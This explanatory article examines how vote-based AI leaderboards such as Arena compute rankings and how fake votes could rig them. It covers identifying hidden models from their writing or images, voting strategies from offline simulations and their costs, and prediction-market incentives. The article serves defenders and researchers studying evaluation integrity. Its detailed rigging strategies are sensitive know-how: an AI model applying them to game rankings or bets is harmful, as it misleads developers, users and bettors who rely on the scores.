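# Defending AI Leaderboards and Preference Data Against Fake Votes

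## How does a crowd of votes become a ranking of AI models?

Vote-based leaderboards rank AI models by users' preferences. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two models side by side, and picks the better one without knowing which model wrote which. Software combines many thousands of these choices into one score per model. The largest such leaderboard, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, and took its present name in 2026. AI developers cite its scores when they release models. They also collect the same kind of choice, often from paid workers, as training data.

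Both uses assume that each vote records what a person thought of two answers, but bots, hired voters and interested parties can cast votes that don't. How much harm these votes do depends on what happens to them after they are cast.

Arena calls one comparison a battle. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, and its main steps still hold. The user types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer in parallel. The user can keep talking to both before choosing one side or pressing "tie" or "both are bad." According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names immediately after the vote, counts only votes cast before that moment towards the rankings, and draws a new pair of models for the next round. Users can vote as often as they like or not at all. Any battle a user starts is an interaction, whether or not a vote follows. This distinction matters when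 estimating the effort an attack takes, because someone who wants to help one particular model has to start many battles before that model appears.

According to Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, a vote for model A over model B adds one record to the data, a tie adds two (one in each direction), and an abstention adds none.

Arena also collects votes from chats that begin with a single model. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of these ordinary chats into battles partway through, and since May it has counted the resulting votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to, so it added a correction for each bias to its calculation. A defender looking for odd voting patterns has to allow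 for the fact that honest voters also have habits unrelated to quality.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns the records into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments that compare things in pairs. Every competitor gets a single number. If one AI model's number exceeds another's by *d* points, the probability *p* that a voter prefers the first is

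$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess ratings and only set the size of a point. With a lead of 50 points, 10 to the power of −50/400 is about 0.75, so *p* is 1/1.75, or about 57%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 200 points to every model's score would not change them.

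The differences at the top of the table are small. On the text board that Arena (2026) published for 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501. By the formula, this 26-point gap means voters would prefer the first model to the tenth about 54% of the time.

Nobody observes these ratings directly, so the software looks for the set of ratings that would have made the recorded votes most probable. It starts with a guess and uses the formula to calculate how likely each recorded vote was. If models with low ratings keep beating models with high ones, the guess is poor. The software then adjusts the ratings and repeats the calculation until no change improves the fit. At that point, the total wins the formula predicts for each model across its battles match the wins it actually had.

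Because a single calculation produces all the ratings, every vote affects every model's rating to some degree. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, the formula predicts that A will beat C 64% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly. A vote between B and C can therefore change A's rank, so an attacker who wants to move A up or down can also use battles that don't include it.

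Arena first used Elo ratings, as chess does, and adjusted two models' scores after each vote. It switched to fitting scores to all votes together in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering (2025). *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) makes the statistical case for the change: if models have true scores, fitting all votes together converges on them, while updating after each vote does not. But a model may not have one true score, because its performance can vary by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. A single rating averages over the prompts voters bring, so it would change if they brought different ones.

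### Intervals, ties and the choice of opponents

A rating fitted to a few thousand votes is an estimate, so Arena prints a margin of error beside it. LMArena's published ranking code computes 95% confidence intervals. If the voting were repeated many times with new voters and prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rating. More votes narrow the interval. In a November 2026 copy of Arena's text board, the leading model had 1,526 points, give or take 10, from 4,273 votes. The runner-up had about five times as many votes (20,779) and a rating of 1,522, give or take 5.

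Headlines quote a single rank, but Arena also uses these intervals to work out a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could plausibly hold, and treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. The leader's score on that board could be as low as 1,516. The second model's could be as high as 1,527 and the third's as high as 1,517, so both could be ahead of the leader, which therefore had a spread of 1 to 3. Further down, a model with 3,995 votes ranked 24th, with a spread of 9 to 50.

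The intervals also assume that the votes are genuine. They measure the uncertainty that comes from which voters and prompts happened to be included. A thousand fake votes for one model would narrow its interval just as a thousand real ones would, making a wrong score look more precise.

The site chooses which models meet in each battle. Chiang and colleagues tested a rule that favours the pairs whose next vote would reduce uncertainty the most. To estimate all the head-to-head win rates to a given precision, it needed 4,400 votes, compared with 6,800 for random pairing. The reduction was slight for the ratings themselves, from 17,200 votes to 16,400. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes the site's current rules, which are simpler. Publicly available models usually have an equal chance of selection, with adjustments "for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience."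 An April version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave the example of extra exposure for new and leading models. Every battle includes at least one public model, and the other may be an unreleased one under a codename. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. If a hundred models were in rotation with equal chances, each would appear in 2% of battles.

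Uneven numbers of comparisons can distort a ranking even when every voter is honest. The University of Michigan researchers found that Bradley–Terry scores were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, and that Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, handled uneven numbers better. On the November copy of Arena's data, one model has 819 votes and another has 194,909. Arena weights the votes so that pairs it shows often do not dominate the fit. This addresses the bias from the choice of pairs, but a new model with few votes still has an uncertain score, and a batch of false votes can move that score most easily.

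### How large the vote is

In June 2026 Arena said it had more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations. By October it was claiming tens of millions of visitors a month, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). When Chiang and colleagues described the project in early 2024, it had 240,000 votes. But the votes are now spread across many separate boards, and an attacker has to outweigh only those on one board. The text board had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in late November.

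Arena also runs boards for images, video, web search and web programming. Its newer board for AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, draws on signals such as file downloads and retries as well as votes. Since July 2026, Arena has shown automatic "AutoEval" scores for models that are still waiting for human votes. The testing company Artificial Analysis has run blind votes on generated images, video and speech, and TTS Arena, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has done the same for synthetic voices.

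### The same choice as training data

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person preferred. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second AI model that reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer. The standard method again uses the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusting the reward model so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts as well as possible which one the rater chose. Unlike a leaderboard, which gives each model one score, a reward model can score any answer, including ones no person has seen. The developer then has the reward model score a chatbot's answers and adjusts the chatbot towards those that score well. Leaderboard votes can also end up in this training, because Arena shares conversation data with the developers whose unreleased models it tests and has published some of its votes as open datasets.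 Datasets built for training tend to come from far fewer people, so one bad rater does much more damage. In the comparison by Chiang and colleagues, a well-known preference dataset from Anthropic had 338,704 conversations from 143 people, an average of nearly 2,400 each, while Arena's 243,329 came from about 90,000 people.

### Votes that express nobody's judgment

Synthetic participation means votes and ratings that do not express a real person's own judgment of the answers. A single such vote is a false vote. The simplest source is a script, a program that opens battles and votes by a fixed rule. An AI agent can also write plausible prompts, read the replies and use the page much as a person would. Paid or coordinated voters are human, but someone else has decided how they will vote. A developer's staff and fans may cast false votes without pay or instructions, by recognising their favourite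 model and voting for it whatever it wrote. If they cannot tell the models apart and simply choose the better answer, their votes are as valid as anyone else's. The last source, found mainly in paid rating work, is a worker with a real contract who hands the task to a chatbot and submits its choice. A test that proves a human is present might stop the scripts and some of the agents, but it would not stop the other sources.

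Hiding the models' names gives some protection, since a partisan voter must first work out which model produced a text or image, a step known as identification. A voter who manages this can cast a false vote that looks like any other, because a preference has no correct answer to check it against.

Chiang and colleagues measured how much honest judges differ. They took 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge them again, blind, checking facts as they went. Two of these expert judges agreed with each other 90% of the time on one pairing and 79% on the other. The researchers thought most of the disagreements arose because some prompts had no true answer. Ordinary Arena voters agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, and GPT-4, which the researchers also tried as a judge, agreed with the experts 76% to 81% of the time. So a vote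 that goes against expert opinion is weak evidence that the vote is fake, and even in early 2024, a voter who secretly let an AI decide would have agreed with experts about as often as ordinary voters did.

Defenders therefore look for patterns across many votes, and two rates measure how well this works. The detection rate is the share of false activity that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine activity that it wrongly flags. In an early trial, Chiang and colleagues tested a filter for Arena on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times over, and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, the filter flagged 13 of the first group and 1 of the second, a detection rate of 52% and a false-positive rate of 4%. The paper reports "90% true positive", but that figure matches the share of flagged users who were anomalous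 (13 of 14), which is so high only because the trial had equal numbers of anomalous and normal users. If 1,000 of 100,000 voters were false, the filter would, at the same rates, catch 520 of them and wrongly flag 3,960 genuine voters.

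## How many false votes does it take to change a ranking?

Take a model with 20,000 votes that has won half of its battles, and suppose someone adds false votes that are all wins. If the model's opponents all have the same rating, the Bradley–Terry formula puts its lead over them, in points, at

$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{W}{L}$$

where *W* is its number of wins and *L* its number of losses. With 10,000 of each, the lead is zero. To gain 5 points, the ratio of wins to losses has to grow by a factor of 10 to the power of 5/400, or about 1.029, which takes about 290 more wins.

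A model with that many votes, such as the runner-up on Arena's November 2026 text board, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±5 points. An attacker could therefore shift its score by the published margin of error with false votes that make up 1.4% of the total. First and tenth place were 26 points apart that month, or about 3 points per place, so gaining 5 points would move a model near the top up one or two places. Closing the 26-point gap would take about 1,600 wins.

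The attacker can add a win only when the model appears in a battle. If 300 models are in rotation with equal chances, each appears in 2 of every 300 battles, or 0.67%. Collecting 290 wins would then take about 44,000 battles, or nearly 1,500 a day for a month, and the attacker would not vote in almost all of them.

More honest votes make a score harder to move, but not in proportion. The number of false wins needed to move a score by one point grows in proportion to the number of votes, while the margin of error shrinks with the square root of that number. Shifting a score by its own margin of error therefore takes a number of false wins equal to about twice the square root of its vote count. A model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, needs about 65 false wins. A model with 194,909 votes, one of the highest totals on the November board, needs about 870, which is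 less than half a percent of its votes.

This arithmetic leaves out several factors. Opponents differ in strength, and a vote changes a rating in proportion to how surprising the result is. A win that the formula gave a 50% chance changes the rating five times as much as one it gave a 90% chance. Leading models win most of their battles, so each extra win raises their ratings less. At a 60% win rate, gaining 5 points would take about 350 wins instead of 290. Arena's weighting also makes a false vote count more in a rare pairing than in a common one. New honest votes dilute the false ones over time.

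The assumption that all models are equally likely to appear matters most, because Arena shows new models more often. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) describe using a script to run 100 battles on the live site on 13 October 2024. They voted only for ties so as not to distort the ranking. Two versions of Yi-Lightning, a model released two days later, supplied 20% of the answers, split evenly between them, so each version must have appeared in about a fifth of the battles. The sample is small, but at that rate 290 wins would take about 1,500 interactions instead of 44,000.

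### Close rankings are fragile even when the votes are honest

When two models have almost the same score, a handful of votes can decide which one ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. They could not try every set, since 57,477 votes contain 1.65 billion pairs alone. Instead, they fitted the ratings once and estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two neighbouring models. They then removed the votes with the largest estimated effects and refitted the ratings to check that the order had changed. Every reversal they report is therefore real, although the method can miss some.

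In a public set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 past another into first place. In those votes, the version that moved up had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. The two losses mattered so much because they were upsets. Adding three or four wins against an equally strong opponent would have had about the same effect.

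The researchers ran the same check on other AI leaderboards and on two sports:

| Data | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (web programming) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
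| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was much sturdier than the other AI leaderboards. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest this is because it uses expert judges and 80 questions written to separate models on skills such as mathematics and writing. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and the researchers found that rankings are sturdier when scores are further apart, so it is hard to say how much the experts contributed. Narrow gaps between scores can make a ranking fragile even if nothing is wrong with the data. In basketball, where results don't depend on anyone's taste, removing 17 games out of nearly 110,000 changed the top team.

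Arena's use of confidence intervals helps somewhat. When the researchers ranked models by whether their intervals overlapped, changing the group of models sharing first place took 29 removals on Chatbot Arena instead of 2, and 160 on Webdev Arena instead of 18. On Search Arena, however, it took fewer removals, 25 instead of 61.

These figures describe the worst case, in which someone removes exactly the votes that decide the ranking. When the researchers instead removed a random 1% of the votes and repeated this 100 times, Chatbot Arena kept its leader in 77 runs, and every other dataset kept its leader in all 100. The two-vote result shows how little evidence can separate first place from second, but not how many fake votes an attacker would need, because an outsider can't delete other people's votes.

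Careless votes can also move models up or down a ranking. Zhao and colleagues took about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, replaced some with random choices, and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th and Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st. With 1%, none of the three moved more than two places. The researchers could not estimate what share of Arena's real voters are careless.

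They then replaced votes with those of an attacker who backed a chosen model whenever a detector recognised it. Replacing 10% of the votes raised all three models, from 39th to 28th, from 36th to 29th and from 21st to 17th. Unlike the random votes, which had moved models up or down, these all pushed the same way. At 1%, two of the models gained only two or three places and the third fell by two. All three were mid-table and together appeared in less than a tenth of the battles, so the experiment provides little evidence about the contest for first place.

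### Telling which model wrote an answer

Hiding the models' names does not fully protect a ranking, because an attacker can identify a model fairly easily from its vocabulary, its style and the length of its answers.

The main study of this on text leaderboards is *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), whose team included Arena's own developers. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to decide whether an answer came from a given target model. Half of the test answers came from the target, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A classifier that used only an answer's word count was right 67% to 78% of the time on ordinary English prompts, depending on the model. One that counted how often each word occurred was right 92% to 96% of the time, and more than 95% of the time for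 most models with the most revealing prompts. The researchers estimated that collecting the answers cost no more than $440.

Min and colleagues tried the harder task of identifying which of 25 models wrote each answer. Their classifier's top prediction was right about 79% of the time, and the right model was among its top five predictions 97% of the time. On answers from three models on the live site, it identified between 22 and 30 out of 30 correctly, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

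Word counts work less well on models that write alike. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tested newer models by showing a detector two answers to the same prompt, one of which always came from the target model. Counting words identified GPT-4o 71% of the time on prompts from Arena users. Cho and Kim instead trained a small language model to recognise the target, using imitations of its answers as training data. Their detector identified GPT-4o 91% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. On a second set of prompts, it scored between 89% and 98%. When the detector saw the answers without the prompt, accuracy fell by 3 points for GPT-4o and 1 point for Gemini, and rose for Claude. The detector was therefore recognising the writing itself rather than judging how well each answer suited the prompt.

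These percentages overstate how well identification would work on a live site, because the target appeared far more often in the tests than it would in practice. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of battles without the target and misses 5% of those with it. If the target appears in 0.67% of battles, the detector would correctly flag about 6 of every 1,000 battles and wrongly flag about 50. The wrong votes would go to many different models and largely cancel out, so they would not stop the target from rising. But the attacker would cast about nine votes for every useful one, giving the site more votes from which to detect the attack.

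Models are even easier to identify from their images. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) had 22 models generate 30 images for each of 280 prompts from Artificial Analysis's image leaderboard. A model's images for a given prompt closely resemble each other in content, style and composition, and differ from other models' images. The researchers compared each test image with every model's typical image and picked the model with the closest match. They were right 91% of the time, compared with under 5% for random guessing. The attacker in this test couldn't choose the prompt, which is also true of voters on most image leaderboards.

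Accuracy reached 99% when the task was only to tell whether an image came from one particular model, though always answering "no" would have scored about 95%. An attacker with access to only one model, such as a small developer promoting its own, did less well. At one setting, the detector caught 65% of that model's images and wrongly flagged 6% of the others.

Naseh and colleagues estimate that identifying one image with 85% accuracy costs about $5.40, because the attacker has to buy comparison images from every commercial model. They call this negligible for a large organisation. At that rate, 44,000 battles would cost nearly $240,000, although an attacker could reuse the comparison images when a prompt was repeated.

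### Simulated attacks on old votes

Researchers have added false votes to copies of Arena's past data to estimate how many votes and interactions an attack would take in total. Huang, Nasr and colleagues used 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users. Their simulated attacker repeatedly started battles, voted for the target model when it recognised that model, and otherwise left without voting. They assumed that identification was 95% accurate and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions.

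Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then in fifth place, needed 322 votes and 18,000 interactions to reach fourth, and 3,127 votes and 206,000 interactions to reach first. Huang, Nasr and colleagues write in their published abstract that altering the leaderboard takes "roughly a thousand votes", which fits a move of one or two places better than a climb to the top.

The number of false votes needed depended heavily on how many votes a model already had. An attacker could push the leader, a version of ChatGPT with 14,514 votes, down two places with 748 false votes. Doing the same to the third-placed model, GPT-4o, which had 77,509 votes, took 3,756. Models at the bottom of the table had only a few thousand votes each, and 381 false votes lifted the last of the 129 models four places.

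The published vote counts may be too low because they probably include only votes in battles where the target model was present. In most of the simulations, votes make up about 1.5% of interactions, which is almost exactly how often a given model would appear if all 129 were equally likely. An attacker who also voted by mistake in 5% of the other battles would have cast about four times as many votes. The interaction counts measure effort more reliably, but they depend on the number of models in rotation. With 300 models instead of 129, the same 3,127 votes would take about 470,000 interactions.

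Most of that effort goes on battles in which the target doesn't appear. Min and colleagues found a way to use these battles, because a vote between two other models also shifts the target's position slightly. In each battle, their simulated attacker voted for the result that would most improve the target's score relative to the model one place above it. They tested this on about 1.7 million past votes, with six target models that started around 92nd place on average. After 20,000 interactions, voting only in the target's battles had raised the target five places, while voting in every useful battle had raised it ten. After 50,000, the gains were 13 places and about 22.

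In a simulation where the site had stopped showing the target, 20,000 votes between other models still raised it by five or six places. Mixing in 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place. These tests assumed that the attacker could see the models' names. In a smaller simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker had to rely on the classifier instead. The average gain was three places when the attacker saw only the public scores and five when the attacker also had the past votes.

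Min and colleagues write in their abstract that "hundreds" of new votes can improve a model's ranking. This is plausible in the middle of the table, where the first 5,000 votes raised a model by an average of five places, or one place per thousand votes. Near the top, the gains were much smaller. Min and colleagues also tested the 22 models from the study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, many of them leading models, and the average gain was about two places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth, and GPT-4o mini, which started fourth, did not move.

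The two studies also count votes differently. Min and colleagues include battles in which the attacker abstained, which Huang, Nasr and colleagues count as interactions but not as votes. The fair comparison for the "hundreds of votes" in the first paper is therefore the 206,000 interactions in the second, not its 3,127 votes, and even then the starting positions differ.

Cho and Kim simulated an intermediate strategy. Their attacker voted for the target model whenever it appeared and, in battles without the target, against any of the top three models. They used about 140,000 votes that Arena released in July 2025 and recalculated the ranking after every 100 new votes. OpenAI's o3, which started in fifth place, needed 45,800 interactions to reach first place if the attacker voted only in o3's battles. Voting against rivals as well cut this to 22,200, and cut the number needed to reach second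 place from 16,800 to 2,000.

| Study and method | Past votes | Change in rank | Interactions | False votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues, target's battles only | 1.67 million | 5th to 4th | 18,000 | 322 |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues, target's battles only | 1.67 million | 5th to 1st | 206,000 | 3,127 |
| Min and colleagues, target's battles only | 1.7 million | 92nd to 87th | 20,000 | about 310 |
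| Min and colleagues, all useful battles | 1.7 million | 92nd to 82nd | 20,000 | up to 20,000 |
| Cho and Kim, target's battles only | 140,000 | 5th to 1st | 45,800 | 1,618 |
| Cho and Kim, top rivals' battles too | 140,000 | 5th to 1st | 22,200 | 3,066 |

The figure of about 310 is an estimate based on how often one of 129 models would appear. The ranks for Min and colleagues' study are averages over its six targets.

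The table shows that an attacker who uses more of the battles needs fewer interactions but casts more false votes for the same result. In the simulation with o3, halving the interactions nearly doubled the votes. Which method is easier in practice depends on whether the site limits how many battles a person can start or looks for odd voting patterns.

Better identification helped less than this change in voting. Cho and Kim found that moving o3 to first place took 22,200 interactions with their own detector and the same number with one that only measured the length of answers in words. A good detector made more difference for models that started further down. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, in 45th place, needed 64,700 interactions to reach the top with their detector and 99,300 with the one that measured length. Making a site's models harder to tell apart might therefore add fewer interactions to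 an attack than the identification figures suggest.

All of these simulations ran offline, using old votes and a leaderboard with no defenses. The real site limits and screens its voters, and Cho and Kim warn that their counts are useful for comparing methods, not for estimating what a real attack would require. Zhao and colleagues did test the live site, and their script got past the bot checks of the time, but it cast only 100 tied votes, far fewer than the tens of thousands of interactions in the simulations.

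Arena has also grown since then, and by November 2026 its text board had over five times as many votes as the larger simulations used. That growth only partly protects its leading models, because how easily a model's score moves depends more on the number of votes on that model than on the board's total, and new models keep reaching the top with few votes. The five leading models in the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues had between 14,514 and 77,509 votes each, while the leader in one November copy of the board had 4,273. By the arithmetic of the opening example, 60 to 75 false votes would move that leader's score by 5 points, and it was only 4 points ahead of the runner-up.

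## Who has a motive, and has it happened?

AI developers have the most obvious reason to want a higher rank, since they cite their ranks in launch announcements. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) calls the leaderboard the de facto scorecard for the most advanced models. The effect of a good rank on sales is hard to measure, because models that rank well are usually good and would have found customers anyway. But first place is much more useful in advertising than fourth, and a few points can separate the two.

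A developer could also cheat more easily than an outsider, because it knows how its own model writes. But it would risk more, because exposure would damage the reputation it was trying to build. Employees and fans acting on their own risk less, and the developer may never know what they did.

Arena has commercial interests too, because the companies it ranks are also its customers. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how users judge their models. Its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million in June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so Arena's growth is tied to how actively the labs test and release models, as the research firm Sacra points out. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies Arena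 works with. In October 2026 investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Design Arena, a smaller leaderboard that also relies on votes, has a similar business. Sacra's *Design Arena* reports that most of its revenue comes from private evaluations and preference data for AI developers. Design Arena had about 5.3 million users and roughly ten employees in August 2026.

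Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who has worked on preventing online abuse, argues that Arena has no incentive to say publicly that a lab has used bots. Labs give Arena early access to unreleased models, and an accusation could end that. Goedecke doesn't accuse any particular lab. Arena also has a strong reason to keep false votes out of its scores, since customers wouldn't pay for a ranking they believed to be rigged. When it announced the October funding, it said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on this role, IT之家 reported. Both incentives favour removing false votes quietly, so the lack of public announcements is weak evidence that no one has tried to rig the rankings.

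### Bets on the ranking

People with no connection to an AI company can also profit from the ranking by betting on it. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. In January 2025, the prediction market Polymarket was already taking bets on which model would lead Arena at the end of the month, and its prices implied an 83% chance for Google's Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT, according to a post by Mousterou (2025). Kalshi, a rival exchange, offers similar contracts.

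Both sites settle these bets by looking at Arena's text leaderboard at a fixed time. They use the version without "style control", Arena's statistical adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of answers. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives the rules for the markets that end on 31 December 2026:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What a contract covers | One named model | Any eligible model from one company |
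| Time of the check | 10 a.m. Eastern | Noon Eastern |
| Main measure | Rank (UB), the best rank in a model's rank spread | Rank |
| Tie-breaks, in order | Arena score, number of votes, earlier release | Arena score before rounding, alphabetical order of companies |

Arena's margins of error do little to hinder a manipulator under these rules. Several models can share first place on Kalshi's measure, and the one with the higher score then wins, however small the difference. Polymarket also breaks ties by score, down to decimals that the leaderboard doesn't show. A half-point lead can therefore decide a bet even though it is too small to separate the two models statistically.

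The sums are large for a contest decided by volunteers' votes. According to DeFi Rate's monthly figures, trading volume in the 12 months to October 2026 was about $187 million on Polymarket's "best AI model" markets and about $11 million on Kalshi's. Polymarket's monthly volume fell from a peak of $36.3 million in December 2025 to $4.2 million in October 2026. The two sites' November markets had drawn a combined total of about $1.95 million by 24 November.

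Trading volume overstates what a manipulator could win. It counts the same contract each time it changes hands, and much of it can involve companies with little chance of winning. In Polymarket's January 2026 market, contracts on Meituan and Mistral accounted for $14.8 million of the $29 million total, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*. Contracts on Google, which won, accounted for $1.7 million.

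Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract terms also set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per trader on each model. In American futures markets, the exchange can usually question a trader who passes such a level and tell them to stop buying, but the level isn't a strict limit. Another Kalshi market lets traders bet on which companies will have a top-ranked model at any time in 2026. Its rules, as shown on Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, bar employees of the organisation that publishes the ranking and anyone with inside information. These bans target insiders, but outsiders can also rig votes.

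A manipulator can expect to profit without being certain of success. Suppose someone spends $10,000 on 50,000 contracts at 20 cents each, which will pay $50,000 in total if the chosen model finishes first. If the model has a 20% chance, the expected payout is $10,000 and the bet breaks even on average. If false votes raise the chance to 70%, the expected payout is $35,000, so the person could spend up to $25,000 on the votes without expecting a loss. In practice the margin would be smaller, because buying 50,000 contracts in a thin market pushes up the price. Even so, a few thousand dollars of expected profit could pay for a campaign if the top two models are close and a few hundred votes can separate them, as in some of the simulations.

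### Why a fixed deadline helps

A developer that wants lasting publicity has to keep its model's rank up for weeks, but someone with a bet needs the false votes to count only until the leaderboard is checked to settle the market. Under Kalshi's terms, revisions to the ranking don't count after the contract expires at 10 a.m. Kalshi pays by the next day unless it opens a review. If Arena found a coordinated group of voters a week later and deleted all their votes, the leaderboard would be corrected but the payout wouldn't change.

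This happened on Spotify in June 2026. Castle, a company that sells bot detection, describes the case in a blog post. Kalshi had a market on whether the singer Malcolm Todd would have a number-one song on Spotify's US chart before the end of the month, and traders put the chance at about 2.5%. Streams of his song "Earrings" then rose suddenly, and it briefly topped the daily chart, which Kalshi used to settle the market. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams that it judged artificial, and the song dropped from first to fourth. By then, traders who had bet on Todd could have made about 20 times their stake.

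There is no public proof that anyone holding a bet paid for the streams, and no evidence that Todd or his team were involved. Artificial streams also earn royalties and help promote songs, so the timing could be a coincidence. Either way, the case shows that a platform can correctly detect false activity too late to affect a bet. An AI leaderboard that cleans its data after publishing a ranking would have the same problem.

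Castle suggests that prediction markets delay settlement while a platform is still checking for fraud, state in advance what happens if the platform corrects the figure, and keep the money at stake below the likely cost of an attack. A leaderboard's operator can't impose these rules and may not even know that a market exists. It sees only the votes. A trader's campaign could be especially puzzling to investigate because the model that benefits may belong to a company that knows nothing about the campaign.

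Bettors can also profit from smaller changes than a new leader. Polymarket's market on which company would have the second-best model at the end of December 2025 drew $2 million in trades, according to Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December*. The Kalshi market shown on Solflare appears to pay if a company reaches first place at any point in the year, which would let a manipulator wait until the gap to the leader is smallest.

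### A claim nobody has settled

In early 2025 a Reddit user claimed to have cast automated votes on Arena to influence the ranking, and to have won bets on the result. Moderators later deleted the post, but the discussion beneath it survives. Commenters who had read the post put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000, with the larger figure coming from two markets.

The poster argued that others must be doing the same, and named Google as a likely culprit. Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google on AI products for developers, replied that Google did not do this and that doing so would defeat the purpose of the leaderboard. He added that he could not speak for anyone else on the internet.

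Arena answered that its protections, which included CAPTCHAs, would stop a simple script, and that an attacker might not notice the site filtering out their votes. It also said it would release a test showing that this kind of attack failed. One commenter said Arena had also asked for the post to be removed.

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI and statistics, noticed that Arena had described its defences in general but had not said that it blocked these particular votes, although the post had given enough detail for Arena to find them. In his experience, an organisation that responds to news of a hack by listing its defences and asking for the claim's removal has usually been hacked.

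His objection has some merit, but Arena may have been vague for another reason. Silent filtering works best when attackers can't tell which of their votes counted, so confirming that it had caught a particular batch would have helped them. The poster's winnings don't prove that the false votes counted, either. Someone who bets on a favourite will usually win even if the site discards every false vote, and the favourite in early January 2025 had an 83% chance. To decide between the two accounts, outsiders would need Arena's record of the votes, including which ones it excluded and when. Arena has not published one, and the dispute was never settled in public.

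Around the same time, in January 2025, Arena added a note to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a study its developers had helped to write. Arena wrote that it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard." The Reddit user's account is hard to reconcile with this unless the votes came after the note, Arena missed them, or the user made the story up. Even if the story is false, Arena may have missed other attempts.

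No later case of false voting on Arena or a similar AI leaderboard appears to have become public. In 2026, Castle looked for examples of bots influencing prediction markets. It found bets that depended on Arena's ranking, but its evidence of rigged votes there came from researchers' offline simulations. Other sites where people can vote easily deal with manipulation constantly. According to Castle, Reddit said in July 2026 that it was revoking nearly two million fake votes a day. Reddit votes are easier to cast than votes for a chosen model on Arena, but the motives on Arena are at least as strong, and it would be surprising if nobody had tried.

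### Gaining places with real votes

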